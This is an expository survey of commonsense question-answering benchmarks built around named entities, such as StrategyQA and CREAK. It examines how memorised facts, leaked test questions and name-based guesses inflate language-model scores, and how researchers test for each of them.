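# Popular entities, memorised facts and unseen-entity tests of commonsense reasoning in language models

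## Commonsense questions about named people, places and things

Commonsense reasoning is the use of everyday background knowledge to reach conclusions that nobody has stated. For example, someone who hears that a friend left ice cream in a hot car can infer that it melted. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) include in this knowledge how objects behave, what tends to follow from an event, and what people believe, want and feel. They note that researchers do not usually treat commonsense reasoning as one skill with a formal definition.

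Researchers test for this ability in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Researchers disagree about how much such scores mean. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models on four widely used commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that call for similar background knowledge, and found that the benchmark scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the eight.

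Many commonsense benchmarks test knowledge of general concepts. One question in the well-known CommonsenseQA is "Where would I not want a fox?", which requires no knowledge of any particular fox. The right option is a hen house, and the wrong ones include England and mountains. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, drew on ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is located at" or "is capable of". They took one concept, such as a river, and three others that share the same relation to it, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then wrote a question for each of the three that ruled out the other two. Two more wrong options were added to each question, and the finished dataset had 12,247 questions with five options each. When five people voted on each question in a sample of 100, they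 got 88.9% right.

Other benchmarks concern entities, meaning named people, places, organisations, works or things. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, and its title is one of the dataset's questions. *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented a dataset of claims that a model has to label true or false, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". Both examples require knowing something about the entity and combining it with everyday knowledge that the question or claim leaves out.

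*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) sorts commonsense datasets into concept-based and entity-based ones, and puts StrategyQA and CREAK in the entity-based group. However, StrategyQA also contains questions like "Can one spot helium?", and about a fifth of the entities used to build CREAK are common nouns or abstract ideas, such as penguins or freedom of speech. A score on either dataset therefore reflects both questions about named things and questions that would fit a concept-based benchmark.

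### The parts of one question

One StrategyQA question is whether François Mitterrand ever met Barack Obama while both were presidents. Answering it requires some facts, a rule and an inference.

The facts are that Mitterrand was president of France from 1981 to 1995 and Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. The rule, which few people would bother to state, is that two office-holders can meet as office-holders only if their terms overlap. The inference applies the rule to the dates. If one term runs from year *s*₁ to year *e*₁ and the other from *s*₂ to *e*₂, they overlap only when *s*₁ ≤ *e*₂ and *s*₂ ≤ *e*₁. Here *s*₂ is 2009 and *e*₁ is 1995, so the second condition fails and the answer is no. A shorter route to the same answer uses a different fact, that Mitterrand died in January 1996, and a different rule, that people cannot meet anyone after they die.

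The question contains no words about terms of office or dates. Geva and colleagues call such questions implicit. As a rule of thumb, they count a question as explicit if someone can write out the steps for answering it using only its own words, their inflections and small grammatical words, and as implicit if the steps need new content words. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" is explicit. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is implicit because it needs the same steps, but the reader has to come up with the comparison of dates, which the researchers call a strategy.

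The everyday rule is often the least reliable part. For the Harry Potter claim, Onoe and colleagues supply the fact that he is a wizard who plays Quidditch on a broomstick, and the rule that someone who is good at something can teach it. Most readers will accept this rule, though many skilled people teach badly. Toroghi and colleagues similarly object to the StrategyQA question "Could Tom Cruise explain mental auditing?" because it presupposes that anyone who practises a religion can explain its terminology. A model's answer of no may therefore reflect a better understanding of people than the answer marked correct.

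### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

For StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues gave each worker the title of a Wikipedia page, a short description of its subject, and a required answer, yes or no. The worker wrote a question with that answer and listed the facts behind it. To remove questions that were too easy, the researchers rejected any that at least four of five ready-made models answered correctly. To catch recurring habits in the writing, they used three other models, which they kept retraining on the questions collected so far, and rejected any question that all three answered correctly. This screening is called adversarial because it selects for questions that current models get wrong, and it removed more than half of what the workers wrote.

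Other workers split each surviving question into steps, and another group searched Wikipedia for paragraphs to support the steps. The finished dataset has 2,780 yes/no questions, most of them under ten words long, with about three steps each. To estimate human accuracy, the researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves. They could search Wikipedia and look at the steps, and they got 87% right. Most of their errors happened because they didn't find the evidence. They made only 1.25 searches per question on average, so they supplied many of the facts from memory.

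Onoe and colleagues used a simpler method. Each worker saw five entities, picked one, and wrote one true and one false claim about it, with a short explanation for each. The researchers asked for claims that the workers or their friends could probably confirm without looking anything up. They used no models in the process, to avoid biasing the dataset against whichever models did the screening.

For CREAK, 684 workers produced about 13,000 claims about some 2,700 entities. On a sample of 100 claims, the researchers averaged 96.3% accuracy individually and reached 99% by majority vote. They credit much of this accuracy to having first read through the portions meant for testing and removed roughly 18% of the claims there for being subjective, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They also sorted 100 claims by the knowledge each requires. Only 54% needed both common sense and facts that one would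 look up, the combination CREAK was built to test. Another 28% needed common sense and only a basic idea of the entity, and 18% needed only factual knowledge.

### Why the entities are famous

Both datasets are skewed towards well-known names because it is hard to write a clever question about someone you have never heard of. Geva and colleagues therefore drew their titles from "popular" Wikipedia pages, judged by how many people had edited a page and how many other pages linked to it, and asked workers to write about terms they knew or could easily understand. Onoe and colleagues reused the same list of entities. Their workers narrowed it further by choosing one entity in five, and they tended to choose familiar ones. George Orwell, the rapper 50 Cent and the toy maker Mattel were among the most frequent picks in the training portion.

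Toroghi and colleagues point out that there is a great deal of text about such entities online, and therefore in the data that language models learn from. They then rewrote questions from both datasets around obscure entities, an experiment that a later section covers.

CREAK by itself cannot show whether an entity's popularity affects how well models do. Onoe and colleagues divided part of it into four equal groups by how many views each entity's Wikipedia page had received, and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, did about equally well on all four. But they attribute this partly to having drawn on popular entities, so even the least viewed group was fairly popular.

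CREAK deliberately relies on what a model already knows. Onoe and colleagues wanted claims that a model could judge without consulting any text, using knowledge they thought it should have about "moderately well-known entities" that appeared a few times in its training data. They tried to avoid obscure facts and anything that required calculation, such as the time between two arbitrary events. They also report that they could confidently judge only about 30 to 50% of the claims without searching the web, which is slightly at odds with the idea that everyone knows these things. Including stored facts is still reasonable if the purpose is to test whether a model has absorbed ordinary knowledge about the world and can use it. It is a problem only when someone reads the score as a measure of reasoning alone, or of how well the model would use facts that a user supplies.

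### Where a model gets its facts

A model's parametric knowledge is the facts it absorbed in training and can produce without being shown a text. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that is given only a question and answers that Mitterrand's presidency ended in 1995 is using parametric knowledge. External knowledge is information the model receives when it is asked the question. If the user pastes in a paragraph with Mitterrand's dates, those dates are external, even though the model may well have absorbed them in training.

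In closed-book testing the model sees only the question, while in open-book testing it also gets some relevant text. Geva and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa both ways on StrategyQA, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.9%. The model scored well above that from the question alone, at 63.6%, and reached 70.7% when it also had the Wikipedia paragraphs that the workers had picked out.

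Usually nobody has picked out the right paragraphs in advance, so a program has to find them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, the text given to the model, before the model answers. For the Mitterrand question, it might fetch the two presidents' Wikipedia pages. Results depend heavily on the search. When Geva and colleagues used the question itself as a search query, they found few of the right paragraphs, and accuracy stayed at 63.6%. Retrieval helped somewhat more in Onoe and colleagues' tests on CREAK, where adding three retrieved Wikipedia passages raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.3% to 84.3%.

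Facts can also come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object. The knowledge graph ConceptNet holds everyday generalities, such as (gambler, capable of, lose money). Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, mostly holds facts about particular things, such as (Virginia Raggi, position held, mayor of Rome), an example from Toroghi and colleagues. A triple like this gives a fact, but the reader has to supply the everyday rule.

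Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For the two presidents, the model might list both terms of office, note that one ended before the other began, and conclude that they could not have met. On StrategyQA questions, the method in *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) checks the sentences of each line of reasoning against retrieved text and uses the result to choose the final answer.

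Models have become much better at these questions since 2021. With chain-of-thought prompting and no retrieved text, OpenAI's o1 (2024) got 88% of the StrategyQA questions and 93% of the CREAK claims that Toroghi and colleagues had selected for rewriting right. These scores are level with the human figure on StrategyQA and a few points below it on CREAK, though the samples differ.

### What a correct answer leaves open

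Suppose a model correctly answers that Mitterrand and Obama never met as presidents. It may have recalled both terms of office, worked out that they would have to overlap, and compared the dates. It may have only loosely associated one man with the 1980s and the other with the 2000s. It may have seen the question and its answer in training, one of several kinds of memorisation that the next section separates. It may also have guessed, which works half the time when the only options are yes and no. Geva and colleagues remark that even a model given relevant text can answer correctly without having reasoned properly.

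Onoe and colleagues deleted the entities from the claims in CREAK and trained RoBERTa on what was left. It still judged 67.3% of the test claims correctly, compared with 80.3% with the entities in place and 51.6% for always choosing the more common label. Without the entities, the model had no particular person or thing to recall facts about, so something else, perhaps general plausibility or quirks of wording, put it 16 points above the baseline. The model that saw the full claims could use the same cues.

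*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions, written because a bare final answer can come from pattern matching or a lucky guess. One example is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to travel to the UK. An acceptable answer has to name a fact about her, such as her German citizenship, and connect it to a rule about who needs a visa. StrategyQA and CREAK compare a one-word answer with the answer key, so a model can get a question about a famous entity right without working through the facts and the rule.

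## Leaked questions, stored facts and name cues

A model that answers the Mitterrand question correctly without working it out may have seen the question in training, learned the two men's dates from other text, or guessed from their names with nothing stored about either man. A fix for one of these causes often does nothing about the others, though people tend to call them all memorisation.

### Leaked questions

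Item contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because researchers publish most benchmarks online and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. The clearest sign is a model that recites the benchmark's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports this in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. One of them solved the programming problem in its prompt and then wrote out the benchmark's next four problems, which were not in the prompt, in order and with solutions, including the typo "examble".

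How much of a benchmark leaks depends partly on where its questions came from. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination in 29.1% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but in only 1.1% of Winogrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch. In most contaminated cases the answer appeared alongside the question. Crowdworkers also wrote StrategyQA and CREAK from scratch, so their questions had little chance to leak before publication in 2021. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial contamination of two other commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, in both of the training collections it covers.

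In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), models generally did better on leaked questions but still got some of them wrong. The researchers therefore call leakage weak when they detect that a question has leaked, and strong when the model also answers it correctly.

### Stored facts

A model can also answer a new question because it has already learned every fact the question requires. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces training text exactly, from factual memorisation, where it can use the content in different words. For example, a model could explain why cats see well in the dark using what it learned from an encyclopedia article on cats' eyes, without being able to recite a line of the article.

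To study the difference, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, in forms such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The conditions that led models to recite the documents did not always help them answer questions about the events. Bare lists of the facts improved the answers least, and varied documents worked better. If the same holds for real people, models should learn a former president's dates especially well, because so many kinds of text mention them.

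### Name cues

A model may have no facts about a person and still guess well from the form of the name. In their paper *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed this when they asked BERT, an early language model, for the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but wrongly gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

The questions came from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. Poerner and colleagues first deleted questions where the name contains the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. They then deleted questions about people if BERT associated either part of the person's name with the correct answer. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first deletion and to 20.2% after both. The second deletion lowered the score by only about two points, but the score is an average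 over many kinds of question, and this deletion affected only a few of them. It removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

Invented names allow a cleaner test, because no model can have learned facts about someone who doesn't exist. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used them to collect cases where a model confidently completes a "fact" from the name or the wording alone. They also re-examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts, and judged that 510 of these completions probably rested on such shortcuts. Recall and shortcuts also seem to work differently inside the models, with middle-layer components mattering most for recalling facts and late-layer components for shortcuts and guesses.

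Newer models are good at inferring nationality from names. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini only a person's name and a list of 99 nationalities, and it picked the right one 76% of the time. The best conventional classifier, trained on about 60,000 labelled names, reached 48%. The model may have recognised some of the people, since the names are real. Recognition is hard to separate from inference in any case, because a model can guess one person's nationality from stored facts about others with the same name. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a model recall famous people who share the name and infer the nationality from them, and this method reached 82%.

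Models can be overconfident in these guesses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on profiles of invented people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted details such as birthplace. They also taught the models to reply "I don't know" when asked about people they hadn't seen in training. The stronger the link between surnames and details, the less often the models gave that reply, and larger models did no better. For GPT-5 and other large models, Wang and colleagues measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, which is a broader kind of association. These models were more confident when the overlap was high, even when they were wrong. The direct evidence about surnames therefore comes only from models of at most about two billion parameters.

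### One question and four checks

A model trained on the question "Could Barack Obama and François Mitterrand have met while both were president?" may answer no because "no" followed it in the training data. A model that has instead memorised the dates of both presidencies still has to compare them to determine that they don't overlap.

A model can infer little from the names alone. "François" suggests a French president, but not when he held office. François Hollande, president of France from 2012 to 2017, met Obama while both were in office, so a guess based on the first name would be wrong about either him or François Mitterrand. Name cues are more useful when a question depends on nationality or language, such as whether someone would need a visa.

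Researchers have four main ways to check which of these is happening:

| Check | Leaked question | Stored facts | Name cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the question | Detects it | No | No |
| Reword the question | Often detects it | No | No |
| Withhold the evidence | Detects it, but not which of the three it is | Same | Same |
| Replace the name with an invented one | Often detects it | Detects them, if the prompt supplies the new person's facts | Detects it, if the prompt supplies no facts |

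Outsiders rarely have the access needed to search the training data, but they can type the start of a question and see whether the model finishes it word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates this check with a maths problem. The original StrategyQA question, as Toroghi and colleagues print it, misspells Obama's first name as "Barak". A model that completed the question with the same misspelling would very likely have seen it before.

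Rewording a question catches a model that has learned the answer only for one exact wording. For example, a tester could ask whether Mitterrand and Obama were ever in office on the same day. *LastingBench* (2025) also uses a harsher test that changes the question so that the old answer becomes wrong. The correct answer to "Had Mitterrand left office before Obama became president?" is yes, so a model that still answers no may be repeating what it memorised. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the question never leaked, because training on a test question can also help a model answer other versions of it.

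Researchers can withhold the evidence in tests that normally supply a passage. If a model still answers correctly, *LastingBench* treats this as a sign of knowledge leakage, meaning that the model can use what it learned in training to answer a question that was meant to require the passage. The share of questions it answers correctly without the passage is its no-context accuracy, which the next section reports for several benchmarks.

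Changing the name in a question can test whether a model relies on name cues or on stored facts. If the tester invents a French-sounding president and gives no dates, a confident answer can only come from the name, the wording or a guess. Trying names of different origins shows whether the name affects the answer. If the tester gives the invented president's dates, the model has the information it needs, so a lower score than on real presidents suggests that stored facts were helping with the real ones. Other differences between the two sets of questions can also lower the score, as later sections explain.

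### Why cleaning and rewording leave the facts in place

Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data, usually by searching for overlapping text. One common method is to look for any 13 consecutive words that also occur in a test question. This doesn't remove Mitterrand's dates, which appear in encyclopedias, obituaries and histories that share no wording with the question. To remove the dates, a developer would have to delete all of that text, which would make the model worse at answering ordinary questions about French history.

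The rule often misses leaked questions too. Most StrategyQA questions are under ten words long, so they can't produce a 13-word match on their own. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found such passages for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. None of the standard cleaning methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates from MBPP and a second programming benchmark.

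Rewording a question about a famous person doesn't stop a model from answering with memorised facts, because the new version still has to say who it is about, and the model has attached the facts to the name. However a tester phrases the question about Obama and Mitterrand, the model can answer it from the same two sets of dates.

### Whether stored facts count as contamination

Researchers use the word "contamination" differently. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines it as exposure during training to benchmark data, or to content derived from it, that distorts the results. Mitterrand's Wikipedia page fits this definition badly because Wikipedia was a source for the benchmark, not content derived from it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* likewise uses "contamination" only for benchmarks that end up in training data, and uses "leakage"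 for any information a model should not have had during the test.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use "contamination" more broadly. They call it derivative contamination when the training data contain the documents that a test was written from, even if the test has stayed private. A private version of StrategyQA written from Wikipedia could therefore be contaminated from the start. But they count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability the score is meant to show.

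A model can get a high score on a benchmark by recalling what it learned in training, so a high score does not support the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning or the use of evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and singled out commonsense reasoning as a task where it can be hard to separate reasoning from existing knowledge. They advise testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the score, so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning when it only lacks a fact.

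The second step is easy to accept for leaked questions, because the model can recall the answer itself. It is less secure for stored facts, because the model still has to compare the two terms of office unless it has also stored the conclusion or can answer from a loose association. Stored facts are a much bigger problem for a benchmark that claims to test the use of supplied evidence, because a model can ignore the evidence and still be right.

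The main reply is that knowing facts is a legitimate ability. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that people almost always want models to learn facts they can apply elsewhere. Onoe and colleagues meant CREAK to draw on such facts, so it would be odd to call it cheating when a model knows who Harry Potter is. But their claim that testing without retrieved text can "purely evaluate" commonsense reasoning goes too far. Such testing removes the effect of search quality, but models still differ in how many facts they have stored.

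Whether stored facts undermine a score therefore depends on what the score is said to measure. If someone takes a model's 93% on CREAK to mean that it has learned ordinary knowledge and can apply it, the stored facts are part of that ability. The score is weak evidence that the model would reason equally well about people it has never read about, and no evidence that it would rely on a user's pasted document, because CREAK supplies no document. Leaked questions would undermine all three claims.

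It is therefore clearer to use "contamination" only for leaked questions, and "knowledge leakage" only where a test was meant to require supplied evidence. Name cues are harder to defend as knowledge. Guessing that someone called Ceccaldi speaks Italian is reasonable without other evidence, but it is still a guess, and it is wrong for people whose names suggest a language they don't speak.

People who publish scores rarely discuss whether the documents behind a test were in the training data. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 evaluation papers, benchmark papers and developers' reports. None reported this fully, and only 11% mentioned it at all. Much of the sample comes from a few organisations, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

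### How a benchmark weakens with age

A benchmark published today can become part of the training data for next year's models. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so leaving the official copy out of the training data is not enough. Research papers can also leak questions and their solutions. Toroghi and colleagues, for example, print the Mitterrand question and explain that the way to solve it is to compare the two terms of office. Angulo and colleagues point out that a model with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if the benchmark was released after the model's training ended.

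Training data can contain the facts a test question is about without containing the question itself. A question written to test prediction becomes a test of recall for a model trained on reports of the event. Similarly, a model trained before a new mayor's election has to rely on whatever the tester supplies about her, while the training data for a model trained two years later may include hundreds of articles about her.

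Bean and colleagues note that scores can also rise without any leak, because researchers keep the methods that happen to work on a popular benchmark. Training on similar tasks can also raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the reasoning benchmark MuSR, its accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the other half, but not on a related benchmark. The related benchmark was so hard that the model scored near chance, which makes the comparison less informative.

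The evidence that benchmarks become more contaminated over time is mixed. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* found that contamination of HellaSwag rose by 8.3% between web data from 2017–2020 and data from 2020–2023. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models trained on text up to successive dates and found no detectable gain on benchmarks such as PIQA and MMLU after the benchmarks were released. About 2 to 3% of the test items shared a 13-word run with the sample of web text the researchers searched, and most of the matches came from source pages such as WikiHow rather than answer keys. The researchers caution that the sample was too sparse to rule out leakage. These results are compatible with the recitation reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, since ordinary web pages may contain few answer keys while some developers' training data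 contain whole test sets.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose to slow this ageing by publishing each question only as the internal numbers a model computes when it reads the text. Models could answer from these numbers, but developers could not use them for ordinary training. This would protect the wording of new questions, but it would not stop models from using stored facts about famous people. Mitterrand's dates were in print long before StrategyQA existed, so even a new question about his presidency has this problem. Questions about new or invented people avoid it only until their facts enter training data, so some researchers build tests that they can regenerate with new names and facts.

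## Evidence that question-answering scores depend on memorised facts

Researchers have found two signs that models' scores depend on memorised facts. Models do worse on subjects that appear rarely in their training text, and they still answer many questions correctly when testers remove the text that was meant to supply the answers. Most of this work uses plain factual questions, such as where a poet was born, so it is evidence about recall of the facts behind a commonsense question, with little bearing on whether models can apply the everyday rule needed to answer it.

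### Counting mentions in the training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions. Long-tail knowledge means facts that appear on the web rarely or only once. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with an entity linker, a program that spots names in a text and matches each one to a database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

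A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read 300 of the matched documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count is therefore noisy, but random noise would normally hide a relationship between the count and accuracy rather than create one.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten matching documents, meaning documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's. It answered more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention just one of the two entities, but these simpler counts no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on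 text that connects the question to its answer, and an entity's fame alone is not enough.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy on Natural Questions and found that it was highest on the questions with the fewest matching documents. However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers suspect that rarer subjects have shorter pages, which are easier to read. The comparison makes it unlikely that the rare questions are confusing or badly written, but it doesn't show that people would find them easy to answer from memory.

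A retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues gives better evidence that relevant training documents cause higher scores. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that matched any of them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had only a few.

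The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall. This could lower its accuracy, most of all on the common questions, because the first model scored highest on those. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Also comparing them on questions whose documents they had kept would have separated the two effects. But they describe the general loss as slight and the drop on the affected questions as significant, so the missing documents more likely explain that drop.

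### Memory against retrieval

Few outsiders can count how often a commercial model's training data mentions an entity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses an easier-to-obtain measure, the monthly views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and used fixed templates to turn them into a dataset of about 14,000 questions called PopQA. They measured only the popularity of the entity in the question, because a system has to decide whether to look something up before it has the answer.

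OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without any retrieved text. On the 4,000 least popular entities it got 19%, hardly better than the 15% scored by a far smaller model with six billion parameters. Most of the benefit of size came from questions about popular entities. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relation. The exceptions included questions about which country something belongs to, which models answered well even for obscure entities. The researchers attributed this to clues in the names, as with the nationality guesses in the previous section.

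The researchers then had a search program add one Wikipedia paragraph to each question, which raised GPT-3's overall accuracy by seven points. On the 4,000 least popular entities, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and the added paragraph beat GPT-3 without it. On popular entities, the paragraph sometimes made large models less accurate, because the search returned misleading text for questions the models would have answered correctly on their own. The researchers therefore built a system that searches only when an entity's page views fall below a threshold. It improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

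On a benchmark made up of famous entities, a search component will seem to help little and can even look harmful, although it may be very useful for questions about people the model has memorised few facts about.

These models are now old, and both groups doubted that larger ones would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have memorised far more facts, but they still do worse on rare entities than on popular ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers had factuality scores between 0.74 and 0.88 for popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 for rare ones.

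The reason for the gap between popular and rare facts may have changed, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages and finds that frontier models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. If that is right, a wrong answer about an obscure person doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

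### Letting the model choose what to say

A fixed question tests only the fact its writer thought of. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead had models list as many facts as they could about a subject, as triples. Their benchmark, BeQu, covers 10,000 entities and compares each list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the list covers.

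In one experiment they sorted 600 entities into three groups of 200 by the number of statements on each entity's Wikidata page. The results differed a good deal between models:

| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 precision / recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision / recall | Llama 4 Scout precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | .690 / .340 | .374 / .354 | .464 / .092 |
| 20 to 49 | .642 / .340 | .428 / .368 | .430 / .092 |
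| 50 or more | .622 / .472 | .480 / .472 | .434 / .086 |

DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as entities became better documented. Meta's Llama 4 Scout hardly changed, but its recall was so low in every group that it could not have fallen much. GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements about them was supported. The lower share might partly reflect the sources, since 20 web pages can easily omit a true statement about a famous person. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 pages for each of 100 entities and found that the first 20 held only 41% of the information on average.

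The rise in recall is also hard to attribute to memory alone. According to the prompt, very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10, so a model that followed it would write longer lists for famous entities anyway. A model may also store more facts than it lists. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the same stored facts throughout, but its recall rose from 17% to 31% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering.

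BeQu also leaves out the most obscure entities by requiring each entity to have at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The flat result for Llama 4 Scout is therefore weak evidence that popularity doesn't affect it, and the experiment as a whole is better evidence of which statements models produce than of whether they could answer a given question.

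### What the measures of popularity measure

These studies use different measures to estimate how much text about a subject a model was trained on. Counting training documents is the most direct, but it requires access to the training data. When that data is private, a public collection can often substitute for it. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of matching documents in each of five collections, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order.

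Page views are easy to obtain, but they measure what people are looking up at the moment. Someone who became famous last month can have many page views and barely appear in a model's training data. Wikidata statements measure how much structured information editors have entered, which may have little to do with current interest or with the amount of training text.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that page views are better than the number of Wikipedia language editions covering an entity at predicting whether models recognise it. Models were also far better at naming well-known entities than obscure ones, but only slightly better at giving the year in which they were founded. This agrees with the finding that mentions of Dante alone don't predict whether a model can give his birthplace. Each fact seems to need its own mentions. Mitterrand's terms of office are mentioned often,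 but a model could have stored many facts about a celebrity and still lack the one date that a question depends on.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the open model Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training data mentioned an entity often and when the question used a common form of the entity's name. Using a rare name for a well-known person may therefore lower a model's score, even though the person is the same.

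In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) show that different measures of popularity and rarity can pick out different entities. They distinguish unpopular entities, which few people look up or link to, from structurally rare ones, which have few statements, links or language editions in Wikidata. India's withdrawal of banknotes in 2016, for example, has a detailed Wikipedia article but a sparse Wikidata entry. They ranked the entities in one test set by 15 such measures and took the bottom 5% on each. On average, two of these groups shared only 37% of their entities.

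A model that scored 81.1% on the full set scored 37.7 points lower on the entities with the fewest page views and 37.0 points lower on those with the fewest Wikidata statements. The task was to match a name in a captioned news-style passage and picture to the right Wikipedia title, in five Asian languages, so these drops may not carry over to English questions about facts. But the two groups overlapped little, so a benchmark of "rare" entities chosen by page views and one chosen by Wikidata statements can test mostly different entities. This also matters for the commonsense questions about obscure entities in the next section.

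### Scores with and without the documents

Testing a model without the evidence is a more direct check, because it doesn't depend on measuring how famous an entity is. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for a benchmark that is supposed to test the use of documents. *N* is the model's accuracy without any documents, and *G* is its accuracy when given exactly the correct ones.

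- Leakage error = *N*
- Answerability accuracy = *G* − *N*

A good benchmark of this kind should have a low leakage error and a high answerability accuracy. Adding the two gives back *G*.

The scores that Geva and colleagues reported for RoBERTa on StrategyQA give a leakage error of .636 and an answerability accuracy of only .071. But always giving the more common answer would have scored .539. Despite its name, leakage error also counts lucky guesses and good guesses, and most of the .636 may have nothing to do with stored facts.

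Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on three existing benchmarks. HotpotQA and a dataset they call both WikiHop and 2WikiMultihopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. QASC has multiple-choice science questions. Without any documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 50% of the questions in HotpotQA, 63% in WikiHop and 75% in QASC.

### How SeedRG renames a benchmark

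Liu and colleagues built SeedRG to prevent models from relying on stored facts. The program turns each existing question into a new one about different entities. It first extracts two reasoning graphs, which are diagrams with entities as points and the relations between them as lines. One graph represents the steps needed to answer the question, and the other represents the facts in the documents. For a question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, the steps run from the band to the singer, then to the singer's nationality.

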